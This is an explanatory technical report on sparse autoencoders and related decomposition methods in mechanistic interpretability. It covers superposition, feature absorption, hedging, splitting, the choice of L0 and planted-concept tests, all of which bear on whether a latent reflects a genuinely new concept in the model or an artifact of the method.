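# How to tell a genuinely new concept inside a model from an artifact of the decomposition method

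## What a decomposition finds and what a claim of a new concept asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain what it computes. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces thousands of these numbers for every word it processes, and most have no obvious meaning on their own. Researchers therefore use decomposition methods, which rewrite the numbers as a combination of simpler parts without human labels specifying what the parts should be. Many parts match familiar things, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Occasionally, one seems to match something that nobody had named. It could be a by-product of the method or a real discovery, since a network trained on more text than any person could read may have learned regularities that people missed.

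### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any given point inside the model, each token has a list of numbers called its activation, and this list is the same length for every token. You can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In an MLP layer, which transforms each token's numbers separately, each position in the list is a neuron.

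Looking for concepts neuron by neuron often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. The network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. A network can tolerate this if only a few concepts are active at once.

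*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in a network small enough to draw. The network was trained to compress five input values of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the inputs were nearly always present, it represented the two most important ones with one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the inputs in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

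Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept active at strength 1 also shows up at strength 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. The network can filter that out by ignoring anything below 0.31. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the direction of the concept between them. The two numbers are then the same as if only that concept were active, at strength 0.62, and a decomposition method has only those numbers to work from. Such collisions are rare when few concepts are active at once.

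A model may also have no direction for a regularity in the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reworks the toy model with all inputs equally important and describes a regime in which the network leaves some inputs out even though its directions overlap. Researchers dispute how well superposition describes real networks, but the most widely used decomposition method assumes superposition.

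### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with simplified letters:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation. The encoder, a matrix E with an offset c, turns x into a much longer list z, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the decoder direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂, which approximates x, is the sum of these directions weighted by the entries of z, plus a fixed offset b. Most papers call latents "features", but this report uses "latent" to avoid implying that the model itself contains them.

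Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity small, on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity and is weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything.

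Suppose the activation is x = (2.0, 0.1) and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, b is zero, and c subtracts 0.2 from each latent. The dot products of x with the three directions are 2.0, 0.1 and −1.28. Subtracting 0.2 gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving z = (1.8, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (1.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.18, for a total of 0.23.

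The first latent came out at 1.8, although 2.0 would have fitted better. Gao and colleagues list this shrinking of active latents as a known fault of the penalty, and their TopK autoencoder avoids it by dropping the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest latents, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. With k = 1 and no subtraction, the example gives z = (2.0, 0, 0) and an error of 0.01. A later version, BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another.

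Researchers usually report two numbers for a trained SAE, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active per input; in the example it is 1. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation. If that average is zero, guessing it gives a squared error of 4.01 for (2.0, 0.1). The first reconstruction has a squared error of 0.05, so it explains 1 − 0.05/4.01, or about 0.99, of the variance. Explained variance is lower for real models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They reported fewer than 300 active latents per token and at least 65% of variance explained.

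An SAE can score well on both numbers and still have found nothing. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case: an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input can reconstruct everything perfectly while having no structure. The pentagon shows a milder version. An arrow there could be two concepts, each at strength 1, or one concept at strength 0.62. Both readings reconstruct the arrow exactly, but an SAE that has all five directions will favour the single concept because its penalty is less than a third as large. If the network had stored two concepts there, the SAE would be wrong despite its excellent scores.

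Other decomposition methods impose other constraints. Principal component analysis requires its directions to be at right angles, so it can't return more parts than there are dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorization represents the data as a sum of parts, with no negative numbers in the parts or their amounts. Activations do contain negative numbers, so work on neural networks has mostly used a relaxed form that, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, restricts only the amounts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops the transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it imitates a step of computation rather than copying a state as an SAE does.

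### How a latent gets its name and its score

Training gives each latent encoder weights and a direction, but not a name. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. They then gave a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it what the excerpts had in common. For one latent, which was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the second model's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

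A latent's description depends on which excerpts it is based on. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples produces crisp descriptions that don't fit weaker ones, while using examples from the whole range can produce descriptions too broad to be useful. Strong and weak examples can differ greatly. When a latent that Bricken and colleagues named for Arabic script was strongly active, the text was in Arabic script 98% of the time, compared with only 25% when the latent was barely active.

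An automated interpretability score measures how well the description predicts the latent's behaviour on fresh text. The idea comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, which applied it to single neurons: a language model reads the description, predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, and the score reflects how closely prediction and reality agree. Bricken and colleagues used 540 such predictions per latent. A cheaper version asks only for a yes or no on each text, and the score is then a simple fraction:

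score = texts judged correctly / texts judged

*SAEBench*, a common test suite for SAEs, uses 15 texts to write a latent's description and 14 others to test it, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). With only 14 test texts, one wrong answer moves the latent's score by about seven percentage points.

A description can also score better than it should. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scored well under OpenAI's method because it covers every activation, but it also covers countless sentences on which the neuron does not activate. And a description can be accurate about when a unit is active without explaining what the unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions by intervening on the neurons and found that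 even the most confident ones had little or no causal force. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it.

### What researchers first claimed

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. For a few hand-picked latents in a dictionary of 4,096, they tried to establish five things: when the latent is active, the context it is named for is present; when that context is present, the latent is usually active; the latent has a fitting effect on the output; no single neuron does the same job; and a similar latent appears in another model. The Arabic script latent did well on these tests. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse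 at predicting Arabic text, and a second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with the first latent's at 0.91. The team said they were agnostic about whether models really consist of such parts or the parts are a convenient description after the fact.

Templeton and colleagues set weaker requirements for latents in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. The concept had to be present when the latent was active, and changing the latent had to change the model's behaviour to match. Their best-known example responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They found it harder to measure whether a latent responds *whenever* its concept appears, and left that for later work.

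Nearly all the latents shown in these two papers had names that any reader would recognise. The closest to a surprise were three latents in the 2023 paper that responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, a difference the researchers traced to how the tokenizer splits digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that its strings, when decoded, contained readable text. Nobody had known that a one-layer model distinguished such strings from other base64, so this was a discovery about the model. It was a smaller discovery than a concept new to people would be, because programmers already knew that base64 can encode readable text.

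### Three claims in one sentence

"We found a new concept in the model" combines three claims that need separate evidence. The *structure claim* is that the pattern is present in the activations and was not created by the method. The *use claim* is that the model learned the pattern and relies on it, rather than just passing it along from the input. The *novelty claim* is that people did not already have the concept.

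Even the definition of a concept depends on one or another of these. Elhage and colleagues loosely defined concepts as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They had considered counting any function of the input, but that would admit mixtures such as "cat plus car". They had also considered counting only what people can understand, but that would exclude any chemical regularity that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might have found before chemists did.

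A hypothetical latent shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the texts that activate it most are apologies that shift the fault to the listener, such as "I'm sorry you feel that way" and "sorry if you took it badly". A researcher who has never thought of these as a category reports a new concept.

The model may represent such apologies and use the representation to predict the annoyed replies that tend to follow. In that case, the structure and use claims are true, but the novelty claim is false because English already has the word "non-apology". A literature search would have settled the novelty claim without examining the model.

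The latent may instead track only wording, namely "sorry" followed closely by "you". That pattern is already in the input text, so even a network that only carries word identities forward will have it in its activations. In this case the method has found something real, so the structure claim holds, but removing it doesn't change any of the model's predictions, so the use claim fails.

Suppose the dictionary is too small, so one latent covers both these apologies and polite refusals of invitations, which the model represents separately. Someone reading the top texts might see "courtesies that close a conversation", a category for which there is no word. The novelty claim would be true of that description, but the structure claim would be false because the model doesn't use the combined category. Steering the model along the latent's direction could still make it write both kinds of sentence,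 because the direction overlaps with the model's representations of both. An effect on the output therefore cannot establish that the model itself uses a category.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether latents reflect what the model learned or are inherited from the text. They shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroys what it learned but keeps the same set of values, and trained a new dictionary on the result. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would. They also argued that because an SAE is trained only on activations, and not on what the model later does with them, any match between a latent's description and its effect on the output must come from the model. This argument is persuasive for Arabic script, where the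 description implies specifically which tokens should become more likely. It is much weaker when the description is loose enough to fit many outputs.

### Why an unnamed concept has no answer key

For a concept that people already have, the structure claim can be checked directly. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 sets of texts labelled for properties such as sentiment or language, and tested whether any single latent could predict the labels in each set. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a "sparse probing" test that does the same with small groups of latents. Text in Arabic script can be labelled automatically, because the characters occupy known ranges of the Unicode standard. A dictionary is incomplete if it has no latent for a property that the model plainly handles. When it does have one, the labels can be used to measure how well that latent predicts the property.

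Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this check "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". It can confirm only concepts that somebody thought to label. A concept without a name has no labelled set, and making one does not solve the problem, because the researcher would have to decide what to label from the description, which came from the latent's own activations. If people's labels then agree with the latent, the description fits the latent, which is what the automated score already measured. If they disagree, the description may be poor or the latent may be meaningless, and the labels don't show which. Templeton and colleagues list the lack of any clear "ground truth" among the limits of their work.

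The evidence for an unnamed concept therefore has to be indirect. A researcher can change something that should not affect a concept the model really has, such as the SAE's random starting weights, and check whether the latent still appears. The researcher can also change something that should affect it, such as whether the model has been trained, and check whether the latent disappears.

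## How the method itself can produce convincing concepts

An SAE's training objective measures reconstruction error and sparsity, but not whether a latent matches anything the model represents. Training therefore favors a wrong dictionary whenever it scores better than the right one. The resulting latents are often tidy and easy to describe, and an odd one can look like a new concept. Researchers have found checks for most of these faults, but some checks need labels, which an unnamed concept doesn't have.

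### Many dictionaries, one reconstruction

Suppose a dictionary contains four directions of length 1 in three dimensions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71). The first two add up to (1, 1, 0), and so do the last two. The activation (1, 1, 0) therefore has two equally good explanations. Each uses two latents at strength 1, leaves no error and has the same sparsity penalty. The model may have built the activation from the first pair, but the SAE could return the second, because its objective doesn't favor either pair.

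A known condition rules this out. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is an exact combination of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is more than twice the number of active latents, an activation has only one sparse explanation. With two active latents, the spark would have to be above 4. Any four directions in three dimensions are dependent, so the example above could not have met the condition. Checking this condition for a large dictionary is computationally intractable, so researchers use rougher measures, such as the largest overlap between any two directions.

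That rule assumes a known dictionary. An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well, which takes more. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem about two dictionaries of *n* latents that both rebuild the same data perfectly with *k* active at a time. If both meet the spark condition and the data contain a suitable set of examples, the dictionaries must be identical except for order and scale. The theorem asks for this many examples:

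k × (number of ways to choose k latents from n)²

For 16 latents with three active, 940,800 examples are enough for a guarantee. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, a modest SAE by current standards, the number has 195 digits. Fewer may be enough. With 16 planted directions and only 50,000 examples, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

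Other proofs rely on assumptions that language models don't obviously satisfy. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when concepts are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, but SAEs on language models usually have dozens of latents active per token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives four less extreme conditions. Reconstruction error must be low, the data must cover the activations densely, concepts that occur together must have clearly different directions, and concepts must occur in varied combinations. The last condition fails whenever one concept implies another. For example, the data never show the word "short" without the concept "starts with S".

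Nelson and colleagues also blame the SAE's design. Its latents cannot be negative, so it uses two of them to represent a direction and its opposite, and its encoder is too simple to find the best explanation even when the dictionary is right. They fixed both problems and added a training term that keeps co-occurring directions distinct. On synthetic data, these changes raised the average similarity between dictionaries from separate training runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, they lowered it from 0.81 to 0.80, although allowing negative latents alone had raised it to 0.87. The theory seems to describe the synthetic data much better than the model's activations.

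A more hopeful result comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations really are sparse sums of concept directions and that concepts occur in rich enough combinations. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must then sometimes use at least twice as many active latents. If a true decomposition exists, it is hard to imitate cheaply. When one concept implies another, however, its direction is no longer fixed. Let a general concept have direction p and strength s, and a specific one direction c and strength t. For any number λ,

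sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

With a positive λ, both latents are active on exactly the same inputs as before, but the specific latent's direction has changed. A latent can therefore activate on the right texts even though its direction is wrong, which matters to anyone who plans to steer with it. With λ = −1, the general latent's strength becomes s − t, which is zero when the two concepts are equally strong, a fault called feature absorption.

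### Absorption

Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "the word *short*", where a and b are perpendicular and each has length 1. On the token "short", the activation is a + b. If each direction had its own latent, both latents would be active at strength 1. L0, the number of active latents, would then be 2, and the L1 penalty, the sum of their strengths, would also be 2.

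If the second latent instead points halfway between a and b, it can rebuild a + b alone, and L0 drops to 1. If decoder directions must have length 1, this latent has to be active at √2, so the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that merging also lowers the penalty in an SAE whose decoder directions can grow longer. There, the merged latent needs only strength 1, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect with or without merging, so the merged solution has the lower total loss. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain a twice.

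They trained an SAE with four latents on four planted directions. When the planted concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only together with another, the SAE merged the two, as in the calculation. The result was less clear-cut when the general concept varied in strength. With both concepts at full strength, the general latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and when the general concept dropped to 0.75, the latent was off. When both concepts occur, a real latent may therefore weaken rather than switch off completely.

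Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. First letters work well for this test because a program can label them. The prompts had the form "dog has the first letter: D". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the activation at the word, and used the probe's direction as a reference for how the model stores that letter.

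In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of S words it activates on.) But it was inactive on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active as latent 6510 is on the words it detects, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

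Removing latent 1085, which anyone would have named "short", affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers repeated the test after taking the probe's direction out of latent 1085, the effect was no longer significant, which indicates that the latent contained spelling information.

The sparsity penalty causes odd behavior in both latents, and someone looking for new concepts could misread either one. The general latent is active on most words that start with S but not all, so a reader who doesn't suspect a spelling rule might look for a meaning shared by the words that activate it. The specific latent has effects on spelling that its name doesn't predict, which might look like evidence of a hidden function.

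To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

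"A is for Absorption" found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs it tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is weakly active.

This measure needs a probe trained on labels, which an unnamed concept doesn't have. Researchers can instead look for the trace that absorption leaves in the SAE's weights. The general latent's encoder contains a negative amount of the specific concept, which switches the latent off, but its decoder direction doesn't contain the specific concept. The specific latent's decoder direction contains some of the general concept. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch between encoder and decoder to detect absorption but warn that it could have other causes.

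*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known repair, the Matryoshka SAE. In the paper's largest dictionary, which had 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on the word "short", the first 2,048 latents reconstruct the activation less accurately, so training penalizes absorption.

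On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Its explained variance was slightly lower, at 70% against 72%, and training took about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent without gaps alongside the specific ones. These results are good evidence that nesting reduces absorption, at least for the concepts researchers checked. They are weaker evidence that the general latents reflect the model's own concepts, because the training objective encourages general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*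 (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same general latents in every training run.

### Splitting and composition

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Neither is wrong, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single "starts with L" latent. But a very narrow latent doesn't prove that the model draws an equally narrow distinction, because the dictionary may have split a general latent only because it had room for more latents.

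Using the same labels as before, they predict the letter from the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on, and count a split whenever an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests at an L0 of 40, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs used about three latents per letter, and Matryoshka SAEs used about one.

More recent evidence suggests that some splitting goes away in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. In the smallest dictionary, one latent responded to words starting with "a" and caught 96% of those starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent caught only 24% of the "ab" words, while a more specific latent caught 87%. A good general latent returned at much larger sizes. The drop in coverage also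 disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active latents as the largest ones. The general latent seems to have gone missing because the SAE had too few active latents to use it, so its absence was not evidence that the model lacked the general concept. It is still uncertain whether the same holds for the token-by-token activations of language models, where most of the work on splitting has been done.

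Composition may be the easiest way to get a concept with no name. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. A sparse enough SAE with room for nine will tend to learn a "red triangle" latent even if the model never treats red triangles as a category. That latent is easy to describe, but one that combines a grammatical role, a tone and a topic might not be, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a new concept.

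One check is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which this split an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". But the result is hard to interpret, because a model can have a real concept of Einstein that overlaps with its concept of physicists, and because the second SAE has its own sparsity constraint. Finding parts shows that a combination might be an artifact, but only an intervention on the model can show whether the model uses the whole or the parts.

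### Hedging

Absorption needs a dictionary wide enough to hold both concepts. When there is room for only one, the reconstruction error causes a different fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular planted concepts. The first appeared in 25% of inputs, and the second appeared only alongside it, in a fifth of those inputs. The latent should have represented only the first concept, but it also included the second at about a quarter of the first's strength.

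A short calculation shows why. For simplicity, suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction, of length 1. If it matches the first concept exactly, the reconstruction is perfect except when the second concept is present, which happens in 5% of inputs and costs an error of 1 each time. The average error is 0.05. Now tilt the direction by an angle θ towards the second concept. Inputs with only the first concept have an error of sin²θ, and inputs with both have an error of 1 − sin 2θ, so the average is

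0.20 × sin²θ + 0.05 × (1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest at about 13 degrees, where the error is 0.038 and the second concept's share is 0.24 times the first's. A latent that is always slightly off therefore does better than one that represents a single concept exactly.

Hedging can occur even when neither concept implies the other. If two concepts tend to occur together, a narrow SAE mixes some of the second into its latent for the first, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this. If they tend to occur apart, the SAE subtracts some of the second instead, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. An SAE with enough latents learned the correct directions in both cases.

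In a real dictionary, the symptom is a latent whose texts contain related but distinct ideas. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers films. In their largest dictionary, separate latents responded to the films and the electrical devices. The topics in the first latent share only a word, so the mixture is easy to spot. It would be much harder to spot if the ideas seemed to belong together, like the apologies and polite refusals in the earlier example.

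The check for hedging needs no labels. Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training it. They also continue training a copy without the added latents on the same text, so any difference must come from the new latents. If an old latent was hedging, its decoder direction should lose some of what the new latents now represent. The *hedging degree* measures how far the old directions have moved along the new ones, minus how far they have moved along the same number of random directions.

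They applied it to SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but every SAE showed some. In one experiment they added a single latent, which came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. A researcher with a candidate concept could run the same experiment and see whether the candidate's direction moves. The extra training takes a lot of compute, since each copy in their tests was trained on 250 million tokens.

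Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but allows more absorption. Because Matryoshka SAEs have narrow inner dictionaries, they have less absorption but more hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs that weighted each level about three quarters as much as the next larger one outperformed both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, although one benchmark improved with higher weights. A single set of weights can't balance every pair of concepts, so some latents will remain distorted.

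### Setting L0 wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE's L0, the average number of latents active per input, has a correct value and that missing it damages the dictionary. Researchers have often treated L0 as a matter of preference, since fewer active latents give simpler explanations and more give better reconstructions. The paper tests this in a toy model with 50 planted concepts, of which 11 were active on an average input, using SAEs trained with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE recovered the planted concepts. At 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right, while at 5 the mixing affected every latent.

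With L0 fixed at 5, the wrong latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the planted directions. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would have rejected the correct one. Starting from the correct answer doesn't help either. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the planted directions but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from them.

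Raising L0 late in training does not reliably undo the effects of starting too low. SAEs that began with L0 far too low and ended at the correct value still had many wrong latents, while those that began too high recovered.

Their proposed check measures how similar the decoder directions are. Mixed latents contain pieces of the same concepts, so their directions overlap more. The researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values and average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions in each SAE. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents predicted labelled properties best at roughly that same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

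This check needs no labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled benchmarks may not exist. A model might also plausibly have learned something in those fields that people haven't. But in one set of Gemma SAEs the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the check is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since an L0 of 750 seemed to improve some latents and make others worse. An earlier study by Chanin and colleagues found that the cleanest first-letter latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50. That study used different SAEs and tested one kind of concept, but it is a reason not to assume that an L0 of 200 is right for every candidate.

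Raising *k*, the number of active latents, can also make individual latents less reliable under paraphrase. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For latents active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, the chance of staying active fell from 0.645 with *k* at 32 to 0.497 with *k* at 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger *k*, more latents sit close to the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push one below it. A training term that keeps latents above their close competitors raised the chance by about nine percentage points. Some of the losses may be legitimate, because a latent for a particular word *should* switch off when a paraphrase removes the word. But when a rare latent seems to respond only to a very exact phrasing, the cutoff may account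 for some of that precision.

### Cutting up continuous structure

So far we have assumed that a concept is a single direction that can be more or less active, but some of what a model represents may vary continuously along a curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention work that found circular representations of some concepts, and Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Each patch has its own set of latents, so someone reading the texts that activate those latents sees separate categories.

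If activations are spread evenly around a unit circle and a dictionary can have only one latent active at a time, the best arrangement spaces the latents evenly, so that each covers an equal arc. With six latents, each covers 60 degrees and the dictionary explains 91% of the variance. With twelve, each covers 30 degrees and the dictionary explains 98%, and with 24 it explains more than 99%. Larger dictionaries produce narrower "concepts" and better scores, but no size gives a natural set of parts. Rotating all the latents' directions by the same angle moves every category boundary but leaves the average error the same, so another training run could produce different boundaries.

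If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point on the same circle exactly. The L1 penalty still favours using more directions, because its worst case falls from 1.41 with four directions, at a point halfway between two of them, to about 1.04 with 12. The number of categories a researcher finds therefore depends on the dictionary size, the permitted L0 and the penalty, even though the model has only one continuous quantity.

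Two geometric checks can help detect latents cut from a circle. Their decoder directions all lie close to one plane, however many there are, so a family of a dozen related latents that spans only two dimensions is suspicious. Inputs should also fall at every point between neighbouring latents, whereas separate categories would leave gaps, and activity should pass gradually from one latent to the next or switch at a boundary that has no meaning in the text. In a real model, other concepts are active at the same time and make both signs harder to see, so neither check is decisive on its own.

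A fix would have to change the basic unit of the decomposition. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses units that each cover a subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single direction. One such unit could represent a whole circle, with two numbers giving the position on it. The researcher would still have to choose how many dimensions each unit has, and a unit with too many could combine concepts that the model represents separately.

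## Testing the method on planted concepts and random baselines

How often an SAE merges, splits or blurs concepts depends on its design, its settings and the data. A researcher can estimate this with two calibrations before looking at any latent. The first is to build artificial activations from known directions and count how many of those directions the method finds. The second is to replace the trained model, or part of the dictionary, with something random and measure what scores the method still gets.

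### Planting thousands of concepts

The planted tests described so far used at most 50 concepts, while real dictionaries have tens of thousands of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 concepts as random directions in 100 dimensions. They made each artificial activation by switching on about 20 concepts at random, scaling their directions by varying strengths, and adding them up.

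They then trained four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activity threshold for each latent. All had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the planted data. For each planted direction, the researchers looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the first version of the test, every concept was active on one input in 160. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. In the second version, frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to about one in 316,000, which is closer to the uneven activity of latents on real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of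 the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but in the first version of this test a dictionary of purely random directions would come close. Take an activation of length 1 and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and keep the 20 directions nearest to the activation. Their average cosine similarity with it is about 0.277. If you add them up at equal strength, the sum extends 20 × 0.277, or about 5.5, along the activation. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 4.3. The share of variance explained is then

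5.5² / (5.5² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.62

Adjusting the 20 strengths individually would raise it further. With this many directions to choose from, a good fit is cheap.

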